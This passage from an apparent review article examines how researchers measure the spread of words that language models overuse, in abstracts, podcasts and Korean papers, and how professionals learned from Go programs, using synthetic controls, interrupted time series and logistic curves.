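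Parody needs the same treatment. If a humorist writes about a lighthouse keeper called Elias to mock chatbots, the story is commentary even if it never mentions AI, in which case a filter that searches for "chatbot" will miss it. Deliberate imitation is harder to classify. A novelist might give a fictional chatbot the vocabulary of a real one, and a researcher might write fake AI text to test a detector. Neither person has adopted the words as their own. With a separate code for imitation, coders don't have to count these texts as human uptake, and the researcher can report the result with and without them.

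Some people also stop using words that they used before chatbots existed. Coders cannot detect these omissions, but they make the old rate too high a baseline. Suppose a word would have appeared in 1.0% of abstracts at its old rate, half the people who would have used it now avoid it, and it actually appears in 1.2%. The usual calculation gives an excess of 0.2 percentage points, but people's own use has fallen to 0.5%, so models account for 0.7 points. The excess is still a valid lower bound on AI use, but much weaker than it could be.

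To measure this kind of avoidance, a researcher could follow writers who often used "delve" before 2022 and see whether they use it less in texts they write without a model, though it is hard to know which texts those are.

### Keeping markers unpublished

Markers that a study keeps secret, so that authors can't deliberately avoid them, can work as well as famous ones. Saad and Ting took their first word list from earlier studies of other fields. They then derived a second list of 34 little-known markers from astronomy papers, including "luckily" and "penultimate", and 30 of these were not on the first list. The two lists gave estimates for 2025 in the same range.

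A researcher could also measure the effect of publicity by publishing only some of the words that current models favour. The researcher might choose 40 equally rare words, publish a random 20 and withhold the rest. If use of the published words then fell faster, publicity would be the likely cause, because a new model that happened to use different words should affect both groups alike. Developers might read the published list and train their models to avoid the words, so the researcher would still have to test new models to separate the developers' reaction from that of authors.

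While the words are secret during the study, other researchers can't test them on their own data, and a dishonest or careless team could replace words that gave inconvenient results. To show that the list hasn't changed, the team can publish a hash of it at the start. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different code. When the study ends, the team releases the file, and anyone can confirm that it matches the hash. The file should include some random characters, since otherwise an outsider could try likely lists until one produced the published code. A team could still register several lists and reveal only the best, so it should also state in advance how many there are.

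Secret markers don't stay secret. Volunteers maintain a public page of signs of AI writing on Wikipedia and may find the same words independently. Once the team releases its list, the words are as widely known as "delve" was, and the next study needs new ones. Researchers who want markers that remain useful after publication can look for words that models use too little. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) points out that an author can easily delete a suspicious word or tell a model to avoid it, but finds it harder to put missing words back in naturally. Geng and Trotta found that the use of "is" and "are" was still declining in arXiv abstracts at the end of 2024. However, the frequency of such common words also changes for reasons unrelated to AI.

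Lee, by contrast, has published frequency tables that let others choose new markers as models change, a dictionary of Korean AI expressions, and a tool that highlights those expressions in any text a user pastes in. This openness makes his results easy to check, but an author can also use the tool to find out which words to remove.

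## Whether people take up model habits themselves

Written text can hardly show whether people have adopted the words that a model overuses, because a writer can paste in a paragraph containing "delve" without adopting the word. Researchers therefore look for settings where no model can supply the words, especially unscripted conversation. Any uptake they find there also weakens the lower bounds on AI use that come from word counts, since people may have written some of the counted words themselves.

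### Favoured words in podcasts

In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues studied speech that was often scripted. Their July 2026 revision covers 824,634 podcast episodes (737,083 hours) in which people seemed to be talking freely. They started with 1.4 million English-language episodes published between January 2017 and April 2026, and kept those in which at least two people took turns speaking. To recognise scripted speech, they trained a program on 399 episodes that three people had rated by listening for hesitations, repetitions and slips. The program was right about 90% of the time.

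To find the words that ChatGPT favours, the researchers had three GPT models revise scientific abstracts and compared how often each word appeared before and after. "Delve" ranked first, with the odds that an abstract contained it more than 50 times higher after revision. The researchers ranked the words without considering which ones had become more common in podcasts.

For the baseline, the researchers used a synthetic control, a method that economists apply to questions such as what would have happened in California without its tobacco control programme. It builds a stand-in for the affected case from a weighted average of unaffected ones. For "delve" they did the following:

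1. They left out the 20 words closest to it in meaning, since speakers might swap one for another, and all words that ChatGPT clearly overuses or underuses.
2. From the rest, they picked the 100 words whose monthly frequency had been closest to that of "delve" over the six years before ChatGPT's release.
3. They looked for weights, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, that made the average of these words follow "delve" as closely as possible over the same six years.
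4. They kept the weights fixed, continued the average past the release, and compared it with how often people actually said "delve".

Most of the 100 words got a weight of practically zero. The result, calculated on the logarithms of the frequencies, was

synthetic "delve" = 0.236 × "arc" + 0.198 × "dose" + 0.161 × "convey" + 0.121 × "trauma" + 0.107 × "Mars" + small shares of six other words

The comparison words are used to estimate how the use of a word with the same history as "delve" would have changed next, so it doesn't matter that their meanings are unrelated to it. As a placebo test, the researchers repeated the procedure for each of the 100 comparison words, as if ChatGPT had favoured that word instead. Relative to the earlier fit, none of them diverged from its own synthetic control as much as "delve" did in science and technology podcasts.

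The table shows how the share of episodes containing "delve" differed from the synthetic control:

| Podcasts | December 2023 to May 2024 | 95% interval | November 2025 to April 2026 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | +22% to +63% | −15% | −35% to +8% |
| Education | +32% | −5% to +75% | −11% | −40% to +31% |
| Business | +31% | 0% to +67% | −30% | −50% to +3% |
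| Sample across topics | +9% | −15% to +32% | −35% | −57% to −7% |
| Sports | −7% | −40% to +41% | −38% | −68% to +13% |

Only science and technology podcasts show a clear rise. In the sample across topics, which best represents podcasts in general, the increase could easily be due to chance. By early 2026 the word was below its expected level in every sample, although only one of the five intervals excludes zero.

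Other words rose along with "delve". Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common relative to their synthetic controls in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them clearly. Eight became less common, two of them clearly. On average, the change in trend would make a word about 11% more common after 18 months. Yakura and colleagues also report about 50%, but that figure is the median of the words' peaks, so it takes each word at its highest point.

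"Underscore", which has spread widely in journal articles, was one of the two words that clearly declined. People were apparently not picking it up in conversation, so models probably account for most of its rise in print.

### The same shows before and after

In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek used a much smaller collection, 22.1 million words from 17 podcasts, mostly about science and technology. They took equal numbers of episodes of each show from before 2022 and from 2023 to 2025. Of 34 words that earlier research had identified as typical of AI, 20 occurred in the recordings. Fourteen of these became more frequent, five of them significantly, and six became less frequent. "Surpass" rose from 1.5 to 3.5 uses per million words and "boast" from 0.8 to 2.0, while "crucial" and "realm" fell significantly.

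The researchers report an average rise of 23% for the 20 words, but their published rates, weighted as they describe, give only about 15%. For comparison, they counted 87 near-synonyms, such as "explore" and "investigate" for "delve". These rose by 3% on average, which is indistinguishable from no change, with 42 rising and 45 falling. A general drift towards formal vocabulary should have raised the synonyms too.

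Use of "delve" rose 47%, but the increase was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence against uptake, because the rates correspond to only about 31 uses before and 50 after. The increase is close to the 44% in the larger study, though the 47% is a change in uses per million words and the 44% is a change in the share of episodes.

Each show contributed the same number of episodes, but Lex Fridman's interviews grew longer, and their share of all the words rose from 21% to 31%. If he and his guests had always said "surpass" more than people on the other shows, the word's overall rate would have risen even if nobody changed how they spoke. Comparing each show only with itself over time would remove this problem.

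### What else could explain the rise

AI-written scripts are the most serious alternative explanation. The program that screened the 824,634 episodes checked only the middle of each one, but the word counts cover whole episodes, which average 54 minutes. A host who chats freely for most of an hour may still begin by reading an introduction that a model wrote. Suppose that 5% of episodes used to contain "delve". A 44% rise would bring the share to 7.2%, and model-written introductions could produce that rise by adding the word to just 22 in every 1,000 episodes. Counting words only in the middle of each episode would show how much of the rise occurs there. The smaller study has a similar weakness because it includes scripted advertisements and questions that hosts had prepared, although Anderson and his colleagues consider these a small part of each episode.

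Changing topics are easier to rule out as an explanation. "Align" rose partly because people were talking about aligning AI with human values, but leaving it out lowers the recalculated average for the 20 words only from about 15% to 14%. In the larger study, "GPU" and "Python" also became more common, as expected during a boom in machine learning. ChatGPT doesn't add either word especially often when it revises a text, so neither counts towards the result.

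Hosts may also have been talking about "delve" as an AI word, since the period with the 44% rise includes the publicity of spring 2024. This cannot explain the whole pattern, because the average change in trend for the most favoured words is nearly as large without "delve", at 0.027 instead of 0.030 on the study's logarithmic scale.

A change in guests is harder to rule out because neither study followed individual speakers. If podcasts began to invite more people who had always talked this way, the words would become more common. Yakura and colleagues did remove the ten shows that used "delve" most, and the word's rate still rose by half. This check used about 931,000 episodes, including roughly 100,000 that had not passed the screening for scripts.

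Many AI words were already becoming more common before 2022, and a comparison of two periods cannot show when a rise began. The synthetic control allows for a steady earlier trend, but a word that was about to become popular anyway would still rise faster than the control. The researchers therefore analysed the data as if ChatGPT had come out on 28 earlier dates, each at least 18 months before the real release. On average, the favoured words showed almost no change in trend at these dates. The change appeared once the measured period reached the real release, and it was largest for an assumed date of September 2023. That timing fits habits that took some months to form, but also some other cause that arose during 2023.

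A change in transcription software can look like a change in speech, because the software fills in unclear words partly from context, and a new version may fill them in differently. In transcripts supplied by YouTube, "um" suddenly became more common around May 2020, probably because YouTube had changed its software. Yakura and colleagues avoided this problem by transcribing every episode themselves with one version of the program Whisper, whose errors should be much the same in every year. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek used the shows' own transcripts where these existed. If some shows switched to software that tidies up speech, part of the change they measured could come from the transcripts. Transcribing all the audio with one program would show whether it did.

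Finally, speakers may have learned the words from other people. A guest who says "meticulous" may have met the word in a chatbot's answer, in an article that a model wrote, or in conversation with a colleague who uses ChatGPT. All three are human uptake, but researchers cannot tell from podcasts which one happened. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) therefore treats the research as support for selected links between model and speaker, not for the whole path. In a simulation by Yakura and colleagues, 2,000 speakers copied their neighbours' choice between two words, and one source that never changed its choice was connected to at most a tenth of them. The source's word also spread among speakers who had no contact with it. Indirect spread is therefore possible, and comparing chatbot users with non-users could miss part of the effect.

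### An experiment with a chatbot

Yakura and colleagues tested the effect of direct contact with a chatbot in a preregistered experiment with 496 participants, recruited online in April 2026. Each participant played 12 rounds of a guessing game with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The participant saw six pictures and had to work out by text chat which one the chatbot was looking at. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to use only one word from each of nine pairs, such as "cup" and "mug" or "to fix" and "to repair", with the word chosen at random for each participant. After each round, the participant described the correct picture aloud.

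Participants then did arithmetic and pattern puzzles for three minutes to take their minds off the game. Next, they described new pictures for an imagined future player, with no chatbot present. Finally, they chose between the two words for each of nine more pictures.

| Stage | Used or chose the chatbot's word | Used or chose the other word |
|---|---|---|
| Describing pictures during the game | 61% | 17% |
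| Describing new pictures after the puzzles | 58% | 23% |
| Choosing between the two words | 63% | 37% |

The figures for spoken descriptions don't add up to 100% because people could use both words or neither. Only 15 participants noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

Because the words were assigned at random, neither earlier trends nor the participants' own preferences can explain the difference. The experiment shows that people can pick up a word from a chatbot and use it after the interaction ends, usually without realising. The test came only minutes later, so it doesn't show whether the habit lasts. The game may also have exaggerated the effect, because participants had just spent 12 rounds learning that certain labels identified certain things, and they were describing the new pictures for someone who would play the same game.

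The words were ordinary ones that every participant already knew. Saying "mug" instead of "cup" carries no social risk, while a person who starts saying "delve" may sound pretentious or, by now, like a chatbot. The researchers note that people adopt each other's words to a similar extent in conversation. This suggests that a chatbot influences vocabulary about as much as another person would, although the experiment had no human partners for a direct comparison. Chatbots are unusual in that hundreds of millions of people talk to the same few.

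### Professional Go

The board game Go provides much better records. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, defeated the champion Lee Sedol, and strong programs became publicly available in 2017. Professionals now train with such programs but have to choose their moves without them at in-person tournaments.

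Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They had KataGo, a program stronger than any human, estimate the chance of winning after each move and after the best move it could find instead:

decision quality = 100 − (chance of winning after the program's move − chance after the player's move)

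The quality of human Go play changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory and then rose sharply. The researchers also recorded the first move in each game that produced a sequence never seen in an earlier game. These new moves came sooner after 2016. They also improved more than other moves, going from 0.61 percentage points worse than the rest to about 0.09 points worse.

Players seem to have learned something about how to judge a position, which goes further than repeating an item the way a speaker repeats "boast". Copying the programs' moves cannot alone account for their improvement. When the researchers set aside the 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, they found that the remaining moves had improved too. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, even though 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21, as had replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's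 line.

An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean Go professionals from 2014 to 2020, a period in which players got access to AI in stages. Play hardly improved in the year and a half after AlphaGo's victory, when professionals could see the program's moves but not query it. It improved markedly after October 2017, when the release of the free program Leela Zero let them try out variations and see how the program rated each one. Professionals who were doing military service, and had no access to the programs, did not improve. They are a useful comparison group, although military service also leaves less time for ordinary practice.

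The same study includes a case of direct copying, comparable to pasting in a model's text. In 2020 a 13-year-old Go professional secretly used a program during an online match and later confessed. Her moves among the first 50 of that game lowered her chances of winning by an average of 1.0 percentage points compared with the program's choices, against 2.4 points in her other 51 games. This is a single case, but it shows that the measure changes when a machine supplies the moves, and why games played in person are better evidence of what people have learned.

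Later research on Go gives AI a smaller or less certain role. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the fates of different groups of stones depend on one another. In professional games this dependence peaked between 2016 and 2019, at a level closer to that of the programs, and then settled somewhat lower. But it had begun to rise around 2008. The researchers note that early Go programs such as Crazy Stone appeared at about that time, although the timing alone doesn't show that professionals learned from them. Better play in general is an unlikely cause, because stronger amateurs show less of this dependence than weaker ones.

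*Opening strategies in the Game of Go from feudalism to superhuman AI* found that AI disrupted the variety of opening moves only modestly and briefly. According to *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), variety peaked in the early 1980s and was declining long before AlphaGo, as many small circles of players merged into a few large ones. Anyone claiming that AI made players more alike has to account for this earlier trend. Play could still have improved greatly, because professionals could replace one set of standard openings with another of the same size without changing the variety.

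David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, describes such a replacement in *AI Finds A Way* (2026). During training, AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered standard human corner sequences and then found new ones, which professionals now study and use in top competitions. A new corner sequence would make a very good marker because a researcher could look up the first game in which a program played it, check that no human had played it before, and list every professional who used it afterwards.

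Speech has no record comparable to Go archives, which include every move, the player and the date. A podcast collection is a changing sample of what a few talkative people say. Go players also have a reason to copy a machine, because better moves win games. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) argues that people adopt machine discoveries when these are demonstrably successful and people pay attention to them. Saying "delve" instead of "explore" has no such advantage, so the word's spread is harder to predict and easier to mistake for fashion.

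The main advantage of studying games is that researchers can sometimes tell who has used AI and how much. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) grouped chess players by how much AI feedback they had received and found less varied openings among those who had received more. Hardly anyone has such records for speech. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek say that to get them, researchers would have to follow the same speakers for years, record how much model-written language each one uses and encounters, and see whose vocabulary changes.

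## How fast artifacts spread and fade

A word that models favour can take more than a year to show up in a data source, spread widely within months and then almost disappear. The question of how quickly it spreads therefore has several answers:

- The lag is the time between a model's release and the first measurable rise of its markers in a data source.
- The growth rate is the speed at which a share rises once it has started. The share can be that of texts containing a marker or of texts that involved a model.
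- The time from 10% to 90% expresses the growth rate as a number of years.
- The fade time is how long after its peak a marker takes to lose half of its excess frequency.

Researchers should calculate all four from shares rather than counts, because archives grow. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, studied 638,937 preprints from January 2015 to April 2026. More than half were from 2023 or later, so the count of almost any word would have risen steeply.

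### Finding the date of a change

If a word was already becoming more common before ChatGPT, its average will be higher afterwards even if nothing new happened. An interrupted time-series analysis avoids this problem by testing whether the trend itself changed at a date chosen in advance. Hubarava and Ineichen chose November 2022. For each of 76 features of the abstracts, they calculated a monthly average and fitted

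monthly average = a + b × month + c × (1 from November 2022, 0 before) + d × months since November 2022

Here a is the starting level, b the old slope, c any sudden jump and d the change in slope. They converted d to a yearly figure and divided it by the standard deviation of the monthly averages before ChatGPT. They did this separately for three fields on arXiv and for medRxiv, whose records begin in June 2019:

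| Feature | arXiv, AI | arXiv, biology | arXiv, statistics | medRxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "across" | +6.10 | +3.88 | +3.88 | +3.10 |
| Em dashes | +2.35 | +1.45 | +1.46 | +2.84 |
| Syllables per word | +4.15 | +3.78 | +2.75 | +1.24 |
| "thus" | −1.69 | −0.68 | −0.78 | −0.64 |
| Deepest nesting of phrases in a sentence | −2.13 | −1.31 | −1.69 | −1.88 |

All of these changes are statistically significant. They also appeared in topics unrelated to language models, so the boom in AI research cannot explain all of them. Hubarava and Ineichen don't attribute the changes to these models, because translation software and editorial fashions were changing too.

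Comparing fields is risky because the result can depend on the units. The trend in reading difficulty, on a standard school-grade measure, steepened by 0.54 grades a year in the AI abstracts and 0.55 in the biology abstracts. In standard deviations, the figures are 3.44 and 2.79. The biology collection is less than a tenth the size of the AI one, so its monthly averages probably varied more before ChatGPT, and dividing by a larger standard deviation makes the same change look smaller.

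The method can also miss a word that rises and then falls. Suppose a word appears steadily at 1 per million words before ChatGPT, then averages 2, 6 and 2 in the three years after. The best straight line through the last three figures is flat, so the change in slope is zero. "Delve" followed this kind of path, and the study found no significant change in its slope. To catch such cases, Hubarava and Ineichen also extended each pre-ChatGPT trend through 2023 and 2024 and measured the average gap between the trend and the actual frequency. This gap was significant in 174 of 304 combinations of feature and collection.

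As a placebo test, Hubarava and Ineichen moved the break to January of 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021 for one feature from each of five groups. The real date gave the largest change in 19 of 20 comparisons, but the earlier dates gave large changes too. For "across" in AI abstracts, the changes were 2.98, 3.65, 4.19 and 4.80 at the earlier dates, compared with 6.10 at November 2022. Hubarava and Ineichen take this as a sign of drift that began before ChatGPT. A simpler explanation may be that the test series still ran to 2026, in which case the rise after 2022 would steepen the line after any earlier break, and more so the closer the break was to 2022. Ending the series in October 2022 would settle the question.

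They tested no date after November 2022, although the change may have come later. Czuma found that em dashes in medRxiv discussion sections stayed near 4% through 2023 and became common only afterwards. A changepoint search could find such a date by fitting the model with a break at each possible month in turn and keeping the month that leaves the smallest error. Some month always fits best, even in pure noise, so researchers also have to run the search on simulated series without a break to see how much chance alone improves the fit.

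### From 10% to 90%

New habits and technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. The usual model for this is the logistic curve:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here p is the share at time t, m is the time when the share reaches 50%, and k is the growth rate. The log-odds of the share, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), rise by k every year, so plotting them against time gives a straight line. They are −ln 9 at 10% and ln 9 at 90%, so the share takes 2 × ln 9 ÷ k years, or about 4.39 ÷ k, to rise from 10% to 90%.

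Siler's estimates for articles from four publishers rose from 12% in 2023 to 57% in 2025:

log-odds in 2023 = ln(0.12 ÷ 0.88) = −1.99

log-odds in 2025 = ln(0.57 ÷ 0.43) = 0.28

k = (0.28 + 1.99) ÷ 2 = 1.14 a year

time from 10% to 90% = 4.39 ÷ 1.14 = 3.9 years

The same calculation for the full biomedical papers studied by Holzwarth and colleagues gives 3.3 years:

| | Four publishers | Biomedical papers |
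|---|---|---|
| Estimate for 2023 | 12% | 19% |
| Estimate for 2025 | 57% | 77% |
| Growth in log-odds per year | 1.14 | 1.33 |
| Time from 10% to 90% | 3.9 years | 3.3 years |
| Logistic prediction for 2024 | 30% | 47% |
| Straight-line prediction for 2024 | 34.5% | 48% |
| Estimate for 2024 | 36% | 52% |

Two points cannot show that a curve is logistic, because both a logistic curve and a straight line can pass through any two rising shares. The 2024 estimates provide a first test, and the straight line comes slightly closer in both cases. For the biomedical papers, that difference doesn't help distinguish the two, because the 2024 estimate has a standard error of four percentage points.

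Three points also can't determine where the growth will end. A logistic curve that levels off at 66% instead of 100% passes exactly through all three of Siler's estimates. The biomedical data offer some evidence against a low ceiling. The curve that fits their three yearly figures levels off at 87% and predicts about 82% for December 2025, while the ordinary logistic curve, which levels off at 100%, predicts 86%. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated 89% for that month, with a standard error of three points.

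The estimated growth rate also depends on how much AI use the method misses. If Siler's method caught only 70% of the articles that involved a model, the true shares would be 17% and 81%, and the estimated time to go from 10% to 90% would drop from 3.9 years to 2.9.

Different parts of a paper can follow similar curves at different times. In 255-word passages from discussion sections, the estimates were 10% for 2023, 35% for 2024 and 57% for 2025. In passages from methods sections, they were 3%, 14% and 28%. The growth rates are almost the same, at 1.24 for discussion and 1.27 for methods, but the methods passages were a little over a year behind. The methods growth rate is very uncertain because the 3% estimate has a standard error of two percentage points.

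A single word can spread much faster than AI use in general. Lee found the Korean verb *sisahada*, "suggest", in 6.2% of abstracts in August 2024, 8.4% that December, 16.4% in December 2025 and 23.4% in April 2026. It then held between 20% and 23% until July. If that range was its ceiling, the word went from 10% to 90% of its total rise in roughly 16 months. Researchers can calculate this only after a word stops rising, because its ceiling is below 100% and unknown beforehand.

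### What a lag is made of

A lag has several parts:

lag = access + production + publication + indexing

People have to get access to the model, start using it, produce a text, publish it and wait for a database or search engine to list it. A preprint can be online within days, while a journal article may spend months in review.

Brzozowski and Chung measured about seven months between the release of Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 and the rise of default names on ResearchGate in December. They describe a similar chain, in which a model is released, many people get access to it, people build paper generators, and the papers are uploaded and indexed by Google, but they did not time any of these steps. The seven months isn't specific to Claude either, because the default names of three model families rose together. One of these names, Elara Voss, was already on 11 ResearchGate pages before 2025.

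Lee's lag of about a year between English and Korean is easier to interpret because it comes from English and Korean abstracts of the same articles. Each pair shares a publication date and a database, so delays in publication and indexing cannot explain the lag. In 2023, "additionally" appeared in 4.3% of the English abstracts against an expected 1.9%, and "insights" in 1.9% against 0.5%. The Korean abstracts did not change until the second half of 2024. Researchers may have waited before using models to write in Korean. The models of 2023 may also have overused particular Korean words less than later models did, but Lee could not check this because all the models he tested date from 2024 or later.

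The date of the first measurable rise also depends on noise. Before the rise, the monthly figure for *sisahada* varied between 3.4% and 7.5%. A researcher who waited for a month above that range would have counted December 2024 as a rise, but not August, although Lee dates the turn to the second half of that year. In Lee's smaller Vietnamese collection, the verb for "emphasise" was already 3.7 times as common as expected in 2024, but that was still within the range of the placebo test, so the rise became clear only in 2025. Differences in collection size can therefore explain some of the apparent lag between languages.

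If every paper took equally long to publish, the delay would shift the curve later without changing its slope. Real delays vary, so sudden changes in usage look gradual in published papers. If all authors stopped using a word on the same day and their papers took between 3 and 15 months to appear, the word's published frequency would decline over 12 months.

### When a marker fades

Expressions in Lee's Korean abstracts peaked at different times:

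| Expression | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "important role" | 1.1% | 2.7% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| "is expected to contribute" | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| "beyond a mere …" | 0.1% | 0.7% | 3.7% | 4.9% |
| *araboda*, "look into" | 6.5% | 5.1% | 3.2% | 1.3% |

"Important role" had almost returned to its old level within two years of its peak. The verb for "contribute" faded even faster. Its excess frequency fell from 7.2 percentage points in 2025 to 2.9 in the first eight months of 2026, so its fade time was less than a year.

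These declines don't mean that Korean researchers were giving up AI, since "beyond a mere …" and *sisahada* were reaching new highs at the same time. A word's excess frequency can fall even as AI use grows. Suppose the share of texts involving AI doubles from 30% to 60%, while newer models or wary authors shrink the gap between the word's frequency in texts with and without AI from 20 percentage points to five. The word's excess frequency across all texts then falls from six points to three.

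The last row of the table suggests a way round this. *Araboda* is a plain verb that people used often and models seldom write. If the old trend had continued, it would have appeared in 5.7% of abstracts in 2026, but it appeared in less than a quarter as many. It kept declining while the set of words that models overuse changed. A word that models underuse may therefore be a steadier guide to AI use over several years than one they overuse, as long as people don't stop using it for other reasons.

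### Incomplete months and false dates

The latest months in a database are nearly always incomplete. Suppose 1,000 papers appear every month and 200 of them contain a marker. If only 600 of last month's papers have reached the database, the count will drop to about 120 and the marker will seem to be fading. The share of papers containing the marker will stay at 20% only if these 600 are typical. If they come mainly from fast publishers whose authors use the marker in 30% of papers, the share will rise toward 30% and then fall back as the rest arrive.

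This could affect the 89% estimate for December 2025, because Holzwarth and colleagues used a copy of PubMed Central published on 23 January 2026, which left out any December papers that arrived later. Repeating the calculation on a newer copy would show whether the estimate changes. In a continuing study, researchers can save a copy of the database at a fixed time after each month ends, such as three weeks, and compare months using the copy saved for each.

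Dates can be vague or false. Holzwarth and colleagues assigned papers dated only by season, such as "Fall 2025", to the first day of the season, which makes some papers look up to three months older than they are. The backdated records on Zenodo cause a much larger error. A researcher who trusted their claimed dates could find Claude's default names in papers that appear to predate Claude, which would make the lag negative.

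The starting date can be unclear too, because developers update models without changing their names. Brzozowski and Chung's list of tested models includes GPT-4o versions from May, August and November 2024, as well as plain "gpt-4o", a name that can refer to different versions at different times. If a habit first appeared in the November version, a lag measured from the May release would be six months too long. Researchers would have to give each dated version the same prompts to find out when the habit began, and keep the answers because developers eventually withdraw old versions.
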